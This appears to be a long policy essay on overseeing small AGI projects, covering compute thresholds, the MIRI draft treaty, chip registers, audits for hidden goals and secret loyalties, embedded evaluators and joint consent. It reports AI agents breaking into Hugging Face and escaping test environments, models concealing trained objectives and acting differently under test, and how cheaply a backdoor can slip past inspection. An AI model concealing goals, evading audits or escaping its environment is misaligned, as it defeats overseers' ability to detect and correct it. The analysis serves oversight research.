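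Builders who start from someone else's open weights are probably not covered either. New York counts a person as a frontier developer only if they have used, or intend to use, the threshold amount of computing, and someone who downloads a finished model and trains it a little further uses much less. Similarly, the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines generally treat a person who modifies a model as its new provider only if the modification takes more than a third of the computing used to train the original.

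The European law otherwise covers smaller projects. A ten-person company that trains a model with more than 10^25 FLOP and offers it in the EU has the same basic duties as Google, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold if it is capable enough. Developers of smaller general-purpose models must still keep technical documentation and publish a summary of their training data, with some relief for open-weight releases. The guidelines use 10^23 FLOP as a sign that a model is general-purpose. A training run of that size costs about 140,000 dollars, which a lone developer might well have. But the Act generally doesn't apply to research until the model reaches the market.

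The builder's location also matters if he releases nothing. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* notes that the state laws apply to any developer whose models people in those states can use, effectively every major developer in the world. New York's law covers models "developed, deployed, or operating" in the state, so it would not reach a builder in Texas who showed his model to nobody.

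The penalties are too small to deter someone who expected to own the first AGI. Morrison Foerster reports that the amendment cut New York's maximum penalties to a tenth of their original size, so a first violation now costs a developer at most $1 million and a later one at most $3 million. A large developer that fails to file its disclosure statement in New York faces a penalty of $1,000 a day, on top of the fees it owes.

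The state laws may not last. On 11 December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order telling federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that they consider an obstacle to a "minimally burdensome national standard" (Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025)). Skadden notes that Illinois passed its law despite his administration's strong opposition.

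### Checks on cloud customers and registers of chips

Many small builders rent their computing power, so the company that rents it to them may be the first outsider to notice them. Banks already have to verify their customers' identities and report suspicious payments. A cloud provider with a similar duty would check each customer's identity, keep records, and tell a regulator about unusually large orders. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed a rule of this kind that covered foreign customers but not an American working from home. It would have required providers to report foreigners who trained large models that could help with cyberattacks.

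A cloud provider can do most of the screening for large training runs without reading customers' code, because its bills already record the number of chips and the hours used. At 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second per chip, a run of 10^24 FLOP takes about 690,000 chip-hours, which cost about 1.4 million dollars. A provider that asked about every order above 1 million dollars would find builders of that size, but it would also question many drug companies and film studios. The bill gives only an upper limit on training compute, since the customer may be using the chips for something else.

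A builder who uses several computing providers might look small to each of them, so a regulator would need to combine their records. Five companies hold most of the world's AI computing power, which makes that easier. Customer checks don't cover builders who own their chips.

For those builders, governments could keep a register of chips, as they do for cars. The seller would record each chip's serial number, buyer and location, and the owner would report any later sale or move. Hibbard's version, which builds the check into the chip, would need less paperwork but better technology. Scher and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that chip checks secure enough for this purpose would take two to five years to develop, though weaker ones might be ready in months. They knew of no significant progress since. Until such checks exist, inspectors have to know where the chips are and visit them.

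### The MIRI draft treaty

The treaty that Scher and colleagues released in November 2025 combines compute thresholds with a chip register. The United States and China would lead it and try to bring in every other country. It has these limits on training:

- Above 10^24 FLOP, training is illegal.
- Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, developers must report the run in advance, including the code and data, and wait for written approval from American and Chinese inspectors.
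- Below 10^22 FLOP, anyone may train without permission.
- Further training of a model that existed before the treaty is illegal above 10^23 FLOP.

The treaty would require anyone with more computing power than 16 H100 chips, in one place or one fast network, to keep the chips in a declared and monitored facility. Governments would have 120 days to find these clusters and register the chips' location, type, quantity and serial numbers, and would update the register at least every 90 days. They would give 14 days' notice before moving chips. A broken chip would stay on the register until officials certified its destruction, and monitors would follow new chips from the factory to the data centre. Sixteen H100s do about 1.6 × 10^16 operations a second, so the treaty's speed limit is like Hibbard's but 16 times higher.

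The treaty would reach small builders directly because it has no revenue test, and its parties would treat any unauthorised training above the limits as an attempt to build superintelligence. Developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025, so many existing projects would be illegal under the treaty if they started now.

The speed limit is there to make the training ban enforceable. Suppose a builder keeps 16 H100s at home, which the treaty allows, and runs them at 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second each:

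16 × 4 × 10^14 = 6.4 × 10^15 operations a second

10^24 ÷ (6.4 × 10^15) ≈ 1.6 × 10^8 seconds, or about 5 years.

Scher and colleagues estimate only 2 years, because they assume the builder uses less precise arithmetic, which the chips do twice as fast, and keeps the chips busy more of the time. Few builders would wait even that long for one model. But a builder who starts from open weights would reach the 10^23 limit for further training in about six months, or about ten weeks on Scher and colleagues' assumptions. The 16-chip rule therefore protects much less against further training of open weights, which is the kind of project a small builder is most likely to attempt.

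### When less computing is enough

All compute thresholds weaken as the computing needed for a given capability falls. Scher and colleagues use a threefold reduction each year, which is at the low end of the estimates discussed earlier, while Ho and colleagues' central estimate was sixfold. The table shows how long the 16-chip cluster would need to match a model that takes 10^24 FLOP today.

| Years from now | Threefold gain a year | Sixfold gain a year |
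|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 years | 5 years |
| 1 | 20 months | 10 months |
| 2 | 7 months | 50 days |
| 3 | 67 days | 8 days |

MIRI thinks the halt may have to last for decades. After ten years of threefold yearly gains, a single H100 could do the same training overnight. This was less of a problem for Hibbard, who thought the rules had to hold only until safe AIs could take over the job.

One reply is to lower the thresholds as methods improve. The head of the treaty's technical body could do this immediately when there was a security risk, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless both the United States and China approved it. Changing the American state laws would take longer. Officials will publish recommended updates from January 2028 in New York and by January 2029 in Illinois, but the legislatures would then have to act on them.

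As thresholds fall, inspectors must also look for smaller clusters. If the trend continued, ordinary home computers would eventually be dangerous. Scher and colleagues doubt anyone could monitor those computers, and think it would be wrong to try.

They would therefore ban research that makes training more efficient. They call this "normally a bad idea" but can't find another way to make the limits last. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for such research, so much of the checking could rely on interviews and whistleblowers. That seems plausible for people in large laboratories, but much less so for one person with a good idea, who needs few chips to test it and no colleagues to write it down.

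Another reply is to leave a margin, as Scher and colleagues do by setting the 10^24 limit below the level they consider dangerous with current methods. If the computing needed falls threefold each year, each factor of three in that margin lasts one year. A sudden advance could use up the margin without warning. They cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut the computing needed by a factor of 7.2, which is nearly two years' progress at once. They also concede that the treaty would fail if an entirely different kind of AI needed far less computing. This is Hibbard's wild card of human-level intelligence at 10^11 operations a second, and nobody has found a regulation that deals with it.

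Thresholds still have some use now, and a rule that works for five years could be well worth having. But small builders are the first to fall below a fixed threshold.

### What a search could find

The size of a cluster largely determines how easily outsiders can detect it. Scher and colleagues think data centres with more than 100,000 H100s are hard to hide because of their buildings and electricity demand. Intelligence services can probably find those with about 10,000. It is unclear whether they can find those with 1,000, and below 100 the search may become quite difficult.

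A two-month training run needs about 50,000 chips to reach the American states' threshold, 5,000 to reach the European one and 500 to reach the treaty's ban. Governments could therefore probably find a project that crossed the American threshold even if it didn't report itself, but they might well miss one that broke the treaty. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the 16-chip rule would be challenging to enforce. They chose 16 partly because a lower number would be even harder to enforce.

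Fundraising and hiring are often easier to notice than chips. Safe Superintelligence, Reflection AI and Keen Technologies all announced themselves because they needed investors and staff. XiXiDu easily found the Singularity Institute, which was asking for donations. Requiring projects like these to register when they raise money or start a large training run would burden them little and give overseers most of the information they need for a first look.

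Secret projects are more likely to come to light through informers, as Hibbard expected. The outsiders who knew about He Jiankui's experiment had nowhere obvious to report it. Reporting has become somewhat easier for AI. California's law extends whistleblower protections, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, and New York and Illinois must set up channels for any member of the public to report a critical safety incident. These channels are for incidents, so they don't suit someone who only wants to report that a project exists. Illinois also defines the "covered employees" who can make reports as those responsible for managing the risk of such incidents, and a company of ten may have nobody in that job.

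In an email a few days before his proposal, Hibbard accepted that nobody could prevent every outlaw project. But he expected that having to hide computers, designers and network access would slow such projects enough for legal ones to finish first. That is still a reasonable hope when a project needs hundreds of chips and dozens of skilled people, but a poor one when a single person can get by with an open-weight model and a few chips.

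## What overseers could check inside a project

An overseer with access to a project can inspect the people, the process they follow, the trained system, and the decision to use it. Good evidence about one is only weak evidence about the others. For example, honest people can train a system with goals nobody intended, and a dishonest owner can misuse a system that passes every test.

| What to inspect | Evidence an outsider could get | What a good result would show | What it would leave open |
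|---|---|---|---|
| The people | Interviews, past conduct, ownership and funding, talks with former staff | Nobody has an obvious reason to cheat | How they will behave once they have power |
| The process | Code, training data, logs, records of who approved what | The team did the work it claims to have done | Whether that work produced a safe system |
| The trained system | Tests of its behaviour, study of its inner workings | It behaves well in the situations the testers tried | Other situations, and any later changes |
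| The decision to use it | Who holds the passwords, who has a veto, how earlier disputes ended | On paper, no single person can start the system | Whether anyone would resist the founder |

### Watching the people

*The Need for Human Friendliness*, the LessWrong post that imagined Yudkowsky as god-emperor, suggests fitting all the main researchers with microphones and cameras. A hundred volunteers would review all the recordings each day. If ten researchers worked ten hours a day, each volunteer would watch one hour, so the plan is at least feasible. But a volunteer watching a researcher type wouldn't usually know what the code does. A commenter also warned that so much openness would make a government more likely to step in, because it might see the project as a weapon.

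The post also considers lie detectors, but says that current ones are probably inadequate and that someone who had rehearsed a false motive for decades might pass even a much better one. Its remaining suggestion is a large team whose members check one another's work, which a small builder by definition can't have.

An overseer can use ordinary background checks, which are relatively cheap, to find out who owns the company, who would profit from it, and whether the founder has lied to investors. These checks should catch some frauds, but they can't show how an honest founder would behave after gaining power.

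### During the work or just before launch

In the LessWrong argument of December 2010, one participant would not have accepted Yudkowsky's word that a finished AI was friendly, and proposed that outsiders supervise the Singularity Institute throughout its work. Supervisors who had followed the project could do the final examination faster and more thoroughly. The participant wanted speed because they expected a friendly AI to start saving lives at once, and for the same reason opposed pausing a finished project if people could examine the system while it ran. Letting the system run during the examination is hard to accept if it might be able to overpower its examiners.

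Another participant was torn about inspection before launch. Finding the bugs would take many qualified people, but if word got out that a powerful AI was almost ready, officials who didn't understand it might meddle and spies might steal it. This participant thought secrecy was the safer default. The objection is stronger against a single inspection at the end, which would signal that a launch was near. Routine supervision from the first day wouldn't signal this, but the supervisors would have more time to leak something.

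Recent experience suggests that overseers should supervise a project throughout its development. Outside testers of large models have often seen only the final version, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing at that stage could not have caught the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, because the trouble began much earlier in development. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, also points out that a company may use a model internally long before releasing it, and that much of the risk depends on the monitoring and procedures around the model. Models can also behave differently when they recognise that they are being tested.

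Overseers should inspect a project during development, because a check only at release would miss a small builder who never releases anything. But an inspector who spends two years with a team of ten will probably become friends with them, so inspectors should rotate from time to time.

### Code, learned goals and late changes

*The Need for Human Friendliness* doubts that outsiders could make a project safe by reading its finished code. Talented programmers might hide something in the code, and could also change it after the review. A commenter added that much of what made an AI friendly would be learned, and that the AI would store it in its own form. Outsiders would need a tool to translate it, and would have to trust both the tool and its supplier. The commenter still saw some hope, because an honest team would need such tools itself and would work hard on them.

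This applies fully to neural networks, since two systems trained with identical code on different data can have very different goals.

A late change can be very small. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, gave a model with 70 billion parameters a hidden behaviour by training it on 6,000 conversations. If each conversation had about 2,000 word fragments, the training took roughly:

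6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.2 × 10^7) ≈ 5 × 10^18 FLOP

At the speed and price used earlier, that is 3.5 chip-hours, or about $7. A builder could make such a change the evening after passing an inspection, and it would not trigger any legal threshold.

One defence is a digital fingerprint, which Forethought recommends in its report on AI-enabled coups. Immediately after training, a program computes a short code, called a hash, from all the model's parameters, and several people store it in safe places. Changing even one parameter produces a different code, so anyone who recomputes it later can tell whether the parameters are the ones the inspectors saw. The fingerprint doesn't show that those parameters were safe, and it doesn't cover the written instructions or tools a builder gives the model. It is useful only if somebody keeps checking the copy that is running.

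### Karnofsky's hundred experts

Even an excellent review may provide little assurance of safety. Holden Karnofsky estimated the risk of disaster at above 90 percent even assuming that 100 leading experts had approved the Singularity Institute's proof of safety. *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 1* reproduces his reasons, which include a quotation from the LessWrong user Wei Dai comparing the problem to cryptography. After decades of practice, cryptographers still publish proofs that a system is secure and later discover that the proof was wrong or used the wrong definition of security.

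Karnofsky thought Wei Dai understated the risk. Even if the definition of safety expressed the builders' values perfectly, those values might lead to a catastrophe nobody had foreseen. Or the goals might be fine, but the AI's picture of the world might be wrong in a way that became apparent only after the AI had greatly changed its surroundings.

Bayes' rule shows what he has to assume. Let f be the chance that a design has a fatal flaw, and m the chance that all 100 experts miss a flaw that is there. If they always approve a sound design, the chance that an approved design is flawed is:

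f × m ÷ (f × m + 1 − f)

If each of the 100 experts independently missed half of all flaws, the chance m that they would all miss a given flaw would be 0.5^100, or about 10^−30, and their approval would be almost a guarantee. But experts who have read the same books tend to miss the same flaws. If f, the share of designs that are flawed, is 95 percent and m is 50 percent, an approved design has about a 90 percent chance of being flawed, which is close to Karnofsky's figure. So he has to believe that nearly every design is flawed and that about half of the flaws are invisible to all the experts. If good tests reduced m to 5 percent, the chance that an approved design is flawed would fall to about 49 percent.

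Karnofsky wrote that without such tests, the plan was the world's largest bet on a complicated theory. One commenter replied that a careful attempt might well fail, but a careless one almost certainly would. Another said that nobody had ever proposed skipping tests. Today's developers test their systems constantly, so they have much of the feedback Karnofsky wanted. But those systems are too weak to do much damage when they fail, and the feedback may not apply to a system that could take control the first time it fails.

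### Searching a model for hidden goals

Researchers have begun to measure how often inspectors find a goal that someone has deliberately hidden. Samuel Marks and colleagues ran a blind auditing game, described in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (March 2025). They taught a language model about supposed flaws in the automatic graders used in training, such as giving higher scores to recipes that include chocolate. They then trained it to exploit some of these flaws and conceal this. The model also exploited flaws that they had never rewarded it for exploiting.

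Four teams investigated the model without knowing its goal or how Marks and colleagues had trained it. Three teams could study its parameters and training data, and all three discovered the goal. The fourth could only chat with the model, and failed. (Forethought says that all four teams succeeded, but Sheshadri and colleagues, who include Marks, say three did.) Four teams is a very small sample. If exactly one team was going to fail and access made no difference, there was still a one in four chance that it would be the team limited to chatting.

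*AuditBench* is much larger. Its 56 models cover 14 hidden behaviours, such as a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions, with each behaviour trained in four ways. Half of the models learned their behaviour from documents describing it, and half from sample conversations showing it. All were then trained not to confess, using one of two methods.

The inspector was an AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model. It questioned each target, wrote a limited amount of text, then made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues ran it 16 times on each target with each set of tools, and counted a run as a success if any guess was right.

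The agent succeeded in 35.5 percent of runs with conversation alone and in 58 percent with the best extra tool. With that tool, a second AI wrote many varied openings in plain text, outside any conversation, and the target continued them. Another tool made the target write the user's side of a conversation. This exposed models that gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers, because the users these models invented kept claiming to work at Anthropic. The agent had rarely found this behaviour before, but with this tool it succeeded in 15 of 16 runs on one such model and 14 of 16 on another.

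Tools for looking inside the model helped less than expected, and one meant to make the target model more honest reduced the inspecting agent's success rate to 22.3 percent. It made models report faults they didn't have, and the agent wasted time investigating them. The agent also misused good tools or failed to interpret the evidence correctly, so a more capable inspector might succeed more often with the same access.

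Success also depended a lot on how the target had been trained. On average, 51.3 percent of runs succeeded on the easiest group of targets and 22.2 percent on the hardest. No tool raised success on the hardest group by more than about 2 percentage points. A builder who wanted to hide something would presumably choose the training method that hid it best.

These results are weaker evidence about false alarms, because every target had something to find. They also don't measure the value of training data, which the successful human teams saw but the agent didn't. Overseers who can't get access to everything should probably ask for the training data before asking to look inside the model.

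Suppose 5 percent of builders would hide a loyalty in their systems, and an audit catches 58 percent of these loyalties without ever raising a false alarm. After a clean audit, the chance of a hidden loyalty is:

(0.05 × 0.42) ÷ (0.05 × 0.42 + 0.95) ≈ 0.022

The audit has reduced the chance from 5 percent to about 2 percent. If the audit succeeded only as often as it does on the hardest models, the chance would still be about 4 percent.

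Small builders can already hide loyalties of this kind. According to *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, people can train simple ones into open-weight models that pass audits by outsiders who can only question the model. In one experiment in *a research agenda for secret loyalties*, direct questioning never revealed the loyalty, even when the auditors knew roughly what kind to look for. These were narrow loyalties in fairly weak models, so the results don't show that a loyalty capable of supporting a coup would be as easy to hide.

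### Forethought's countermeasures

Forethought also proposes measures besides audits, and these assume that the head of the project may be the threat. A laboratory would first write down how its systems should behave. For instance, they should obey the law and refuse to help anyone get around security or insert a secret loyalty. Several independent groups would then look for situations in which the systems broke these rules.

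Auditors would get access to the model's internals and its training data. Ideally, they would also get the training code, the code that generated the data, the full history of changes to both, and logs of what researchers and their AI assistants did. Building a sophisticated loyalty into a model may require very specific code, which would be much easier to notice than the code's effects. If a company refused to let outsiders see all of this, an internal team could examine everything while outsiders examined less.

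The security measures would have to guard against the chief executive as well as thieves. More than one person would review every piece of code. One team would write the rules for the system's behaviour, another would turn them into training data, and a third would do the training, so that nobody controlled every stage. The laboratory would either avoid making a version without safeguards or require several people's permission to use it.

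A separate team would then try to steal an unguarded version and to insert a secret loyalty, under conditions as realistic as possible. This seems the most useful measure for an overseer because it also tests the inspectors. If they miss seven out of ten planted loyalties, then finding none in a later inspection is only weak evidence that none exist.

Forethought also wants laboratories to share information about their systems' abilities and uses with employees, auditors and legislators from all major parties, and to protect whistleblowers. It would give several groups access to the most powerful systems and let governments veto especially dangerous projects. It admits that a powerful leader could remove many of these protections, but not government oversight or the terms of a government contract. Nobody has tried all these measures together, and most of them assume an organisation with many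 employees.

### Yudkowsky's six criteria

Yudkowsky's *Six Dimensions of Operational Adequacy in AGI Projects* lists what a project would need before anyone should want it to succeed. He drafted the list in 2017, and MIRI published it nearly unedited in 2022. Inspectors could use it as a checklist, though he didn't write it for them.

| Criterion | What it asks | What an outsider could check |
|---|---|---|
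| Trustworthy command | Can the people in charge be trusted? | Who can give orders, and how they have behaved |
| Research closure | Can the project keep its discoveries to itself? | Publication rules, and who can see what |
| Strong operational security | Can it keep out thieves and spies? | Whether hired experts can break in |
| Commitment to the common good | Is it working for everyone? | Charter, ownership, promises to investors |
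| Alignment mindset | Does it put alignment first and expect things to go wrong? | Staff and computing spent on safety, launches delayed for it |
| Sufficient resources | Can it afford the work, including the safety work? | Accounts, staff, contracts for chips |

An outsider can check a project's security and resources fairly well, but can judge its trustworthiness and commitment to the common good only indirectly. A charter, for example, shows what the founders were willing to sign, which may not be what they want.

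MIRI said in 2017 that it believed no existing project met all the conditions. It also wanted developers to understand how each part of an AGI helped solve a problem, well enough to explain the purpose of all the system's important computation. Nobody can do this for a large neural network now, so an inspector who applied that standard strictly would fail every current project.

The criteria also partly conflict with outside oversight. Each inspector is another person who could leak the research or have a laptop stolen. A team of ten may keep its discoveries secret better than a large laboratory, but it probably can't keep out a foreign intelligence service and is less likely to have the resources to do so.

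### The Hugging Face inquiries

After the break-in of July 2026, OpenAI let people from two outside nonprofits investigate: METR, which evaluates advanced AI models, and Redwood Research, which works on AI safety. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that two people from METR and one from another nonprofit did the work. OpenAI first gave them two days on site, then invited them back twice, for a total of six days.

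METR reported in August that the agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Three people splitting them over six ten-hour days would have had about nine seconds for each item. The investigators instead delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they acknowledged had far worse judgement than human researchers. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood said these agents' findings were often wrong, overconfident, very hard to understand or missing key details. He also said he lacked good ways to oversee many AI agents working together.

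The inquiry still gave the public an account that didn't come from OpenAI, within about six weeks. But it began only after the harm, and the investigators were there by invitation. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that METR is also investigating cases in which Anthropic's models escaped from test environments and got into real organisations' systems.

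A court can demand more from a project than an evaluator it has invited can. California sued OpenAI in November 2026. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the state's attorney general described the Hugging Face incident as one of 80 that showed a loss of control. If the case goes ahead, the state's lawyers can seek documents that OpenAI would never have shown a voluntary evaluator, although getting them may take years.

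### Evaluators inside the laboratories

In September 2026 Anthropic promised to let embedded evaluators, outside examiners with continuing access to its systems, work inside the company much as employees do. Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Later that month both companies signed the White House accord. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that companies pledged in the accord to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. A company could keep that pledge while giving its auditors much less access than an employee has.

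Anthropic has gone further. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR staff have company computers, office space, and about the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. The METR staff can't see customer data, legally privileged material, or the model's architecture. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR may question publicly without revealing the redacted material.

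Anthropic's other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological threats, is in the lowest of three tiers, where evaluators investigate a narrow question and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Tom's Guide reports that Anthropic pays another evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture, for its work and has run a joint business group with the firm since an agreement in December 2025. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the laboratory they assess.

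OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced on 16 November that the assessors would be METR, Apollo Research, and two other research laboratories, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says six people from Apollo will spend four months inside OpenAI, looking for attempts by models to subvert the controls on them. They will examine whether training rewards subversion, whether tests can provoke it, whether it happens when OpenAI uses the models internally, and whether anyone reading the models' reasoning could detect it.

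Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, was pleased with the choice of assessors but thought OpenAI had not kept Altman's promise. His *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) quotes the terms. Apollo can't publish what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so. OpenAI can ask for confidential information to be removed, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. METR may set its own priorities, but only within one large training run.

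Mother Jones adds that OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo can speak to and can withhold information for security, technical or commercial reasons. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also describes the programme as much more restrictive than the access Altman had promised. Mowshowitz thinks the programme may well still satisfy the accord.

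Evaluators' right to explain what they couldn't check is probably the best protection in these agreements, because it lets readers discount a reassuring report if the evaluators never saw the relevant data. But the agreements seem to give evaluators no power to halt a training run or a launch. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that the assessments may not achieve much if their findings have little influence on a company's decisions.

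### OpenAI's board in November 2023

An overseer may have the authority to stop a project but be unable to use that authority, as OpenAI's directors found when they dismissed Altman. Their nonprofit board controlled the company and didn't need the investors' agreement. Four of the six directors made the decision. They said he had not been consistently candid with them, but gave the public almost no details.

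More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave. They could easily have left, because Microsoft, which supplied OpenAI's computing power and much of its money, offered jobs to Altman and any employees who wanted to follow him. The signers included Ilya Sutskever, one of the four directors who had dismissed Altman. Three of those four left the board when Altman returned.

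OpenAI's directors may have been wrong to fire Altman. A law firm that later reviewed the firing for the company concluded that his conduct had not required it. But even if the directors had been right, they could not have enforced the decision with legal authority alone, because Microsoft had the computers and the staff were loyal to Altman. Employees also had a financial reason to want him back, since they were about to sell shares in a sale that valued the company at about $86 billion.

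To stop a determined founder, an outside overseer needs control of something the project can't replace within a week, such as its rented chips. Joint consent, under which neither builders nor overseers can use the system without the other's agreement, would also give the overseer this kind of control. The overseer needs evidence it can make public as well, because staff and investors are unlikely to abandon a successful founder without being told why.

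### What a team of ten could bear

Most of these checks were developed for companies with thousands of employees. The table estimates what they would require from a team of ten, assuming an evaluator costs 25,000 dollars a month. The costs are rough guesses.

| Check | Approximate cost | Could a team of ten bear it? |
|---|---|---|
| Fingerprints of each finished model | Almost nothing | Yes |
| Keeping all training data and logs for inspectors | Storage and some staff time | Yes, if it starts on the first day |
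| An automated search for hidden goals | Hundreds or thousands of dollars | Yes |
| A visit by three investigators for six days | $20,000 | Yes |
| Two people reviewing every change to the code | Perhaps a tenth of the staff's time | Yes, with some delay |
| Six embedded evaluators for four months | $600,000 | Only with ample funding |
| Separate teams for rules, data and training | Several more employees | Probably not |

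A company like Safe Superintelligence could easily pay for all of this. For a team with a few million dollars, the first five checks would be a small expense, and someone else could fund the evaluators. Six evaluators would be too many for an office of ten, so it would make more sense to have one or two who stayed longer.

A lone developer is harder to oversee because there is no colleague to divide duties with or to review changes. An outsider could hold copies of the developer's logs and model fingerprints, but the developer could keep a second model on another machine and leave it out of both.

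Secrecy might be a bigger obstacle to inspection than money. Anthropic withholds its model architecture even from METR, which has more access than Anthropic's other evaluators. A small team that hopes to beat much richer rivals probably depends on one unusual idea, which may well be about architecture. Showing that idea to an inspector could let it reach a competitor, but an inspector who can't see it may miss the most dangerous thing about the project.

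## Who should oversee, and whether oversight could make things worse

An overseer who has the power to stop an AGI project may also be able to take the AGI. In *Moral hazards in AGI development*, Yudkowsky (2016) uses "moral hazard" to mean that the people directing an advanced AGI might be tempted to use it for ends the rest of us would call bad, such as making themselves God-Emperors. Economists use the term differently, for people who take more risks because somebody else will bear the loss. Yudkowsky tells people who recommend oversight as the cure to "think hard about moral hazard in the overseers".

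A government department, for example, belongs to the same state as the army and the police, so if its officials could direct the AGI as well as stop it, they would start with far more power than the builder had.

### Joint consent

Yudkowsky's remedy is joint consent to each task before the AGI carries it out. He has in mind an AGI that does limited jobs for people. He doesn't describe the machinery, but it might work like this:

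1. Engineers encrypt the finished model's weights and split the key, so that the builders hold one half and the overseers the other.
2. Somebody proposes a task, such as designing a vaccine for a particular virus.
3. Each side examines the task, and the system's plan for it, with its own advisers.
4. If both approve, they combine the halves of the key and the system does that task only.
5. The system shuts down, and the next task needs fresh approval.

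Each side's veto has to work in practice. Yudkowsky gives the example of overseers who could redevelop the technology in a month so that it responded only to them. If the builders refused a task, they would delay the overseers by only a month. The overseers' veto is equally weak if the builders keep a second copy of the technology at home.

Suppose, for illustration, that 10 percent of builders and 20 percent of overseers would abuse an AGI if they could, and that the two are independent.

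| Who can use the system | Chance of abuse |
|---|---|
| The builders alone | 10% |
| The overseers alone | 20% |
| Either side without the other | 28% |
| Only both sides together | 2% |

Giving the overseers a working copy of their own is therefore worse than having no overseers. The 2 percent also assumes that neither side can put pressure on the other. If a corrupt side could bribe or threaten an honest one into agreeing a quarter of the time, the chance of abuse would be:

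0.02 + (0.08 × 0.25) + (0.18 × 0.25) = 0.085

Oversight that gives in to pressure is nearly as bad as leaving the builders alone, so being hard to pressure matters even more in an overseer than good character.

A task doesn't go ahead if either side refuses. This rule works well for most tasks, since work on a vaccine, for example, can usually wait another week while the two sides argue, but it works badly in an emergency, such as an attack on hospitals by another group's AI. The side that minds the emergency less can then demand something in return for its consent. The two sides could approve a few defensive tasks in advance, but then neither could veto those tasks later.

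Requiring both builders and overseers to consent gives no protection if both want the same bad thing. Collusion is easier when a project is small, since three founders and three officials can reach an agreement in private. A public record of every approved task would make collusion harder, as would overseers who serve short terms and whose interests conflict with the builders'.

The hardest problem is probably that an inspector who studies a project closely learns how to copy it, which weakens the builders' veto. One answer is to keep the inspectors separate from the people who hold the key, and to give the key to people with no data centre. Other developers can also catch up within months, so a veto over one system may achieve little a year later unless similar vetoes cover its successors.

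Joint consent between a lone developer and a state protects the public from the developer but gives little protection from the state, because police can arrest him and demand his half of the key. He could divide his half among several people in different countries, though he would then have to trust them.

### The case for secrecy

In the LessWrong arguments of 2010 and 2011, a common objection to outside inspection was that it would reveal the project to worse people. Quirrell, a commenter, thought transparency would mean announcing an AI to the world before anyone had launched it. Quirrell argued that this wouldn't stop Yudkowsky from trying to seize power and would give everybody else the same chance, including some people who were definitely evil.

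A participant in the December 2010 thread agreed that secrecy was safer but doubted it was still possible, since they were discussing the plan on a public website. He expected politics to ruin the institute's project if governments ever took it seriously. *Self-improving AGI*, another LessWrong post, expressed concern that outsiders ignored talk of AGI only because they thought it was science fiction. Outsiders no longer think so, and large companies now announce the goal. A builder today would gain little by hiding his ambition, though he can hide how close he is and perhaps how he got there.

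Another argument in those years concerned publishing an AGI's source code. One participant feared that anyone who had the code could launch it, so the hastiest party would decide for everybody. He thought that publication would protect people only under four conditions, to which he gave these probabilities:

- no AI suddenly races ahead (40 percent);
- nobody bad combines the shared code with secret improvements (20 percent);
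- competing AIs stay in balance at every stage (5 percent);
- an AI can't gain power by making its goals less stable (50 percent).

If the conditions are independent, the chance that all four hold is 0.4 × 0.2 × 0.05 × 0.5, or 1 in 500. They probably aren't independent, because AIs are much more likely to stay in balance if none of them races ahead. His opponent replied that people being harmed by a powerful AI are better off if they have a similar AI of their own. That is a fair reply if the harm is a company cheating its customers, but a much weaker one if somebody releases a plague.

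Hibbard wanted open designs for political reasons. In *Open Source AI* he argued that openness would reassure people that they, and experts they trusted, had a part in the decision. He asked whether the Singularity Institute meant to create an AI that would take control of the world before governments had time to react. It is a good question to ask anyone who defends complete secrecy, because a project kept secret until launch gives governments no time to react, whatever its founders intend.

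But the argument for secrecy applies mostly to public announcements. The participant who opposed publishing the code said that, ideally, trustworthy people would study it at a site they couldn't remove it from. He thought even this was risky, because it would reveal that an AGI existed.

The size of that risk depends on how many people already know about the project. Suppose each of them has a 2 percent chance of leaking it. With a staff of ten, the chance of a leak is 1 − 0.98^10, or about 18 percent, and three inspectors raise it to about 23 percent. If one leak in five put somebody worse in control, the inspectors would add about 1 percentage point of risk. They would be worth having if they cut the chance of a fatal mistake by more than that. A lone developer has a stronger objection to inspectors, because the same three would raise his chance of a leak from 2 percent to about 8 percent.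 The objection barely applies to a laboratory with a thousand employees, where a leak is almost certain anyway on these figures.

Secrecy also protects dishonest builders, and an offer of confidential inspection helps to tell them from honest ones. Suppose 5 percent of builders are dishonest, and that 80 percent of those would refuse such an offer, compared with 20 percent of honest builders. The chance that a builder who refuses is dishonest is:

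0.04 ÷ (0.04 + 0.19) ≈ 0.17

Most of those who refuse are still honest, so refusal is a reason to look harder and no proof of guilt.

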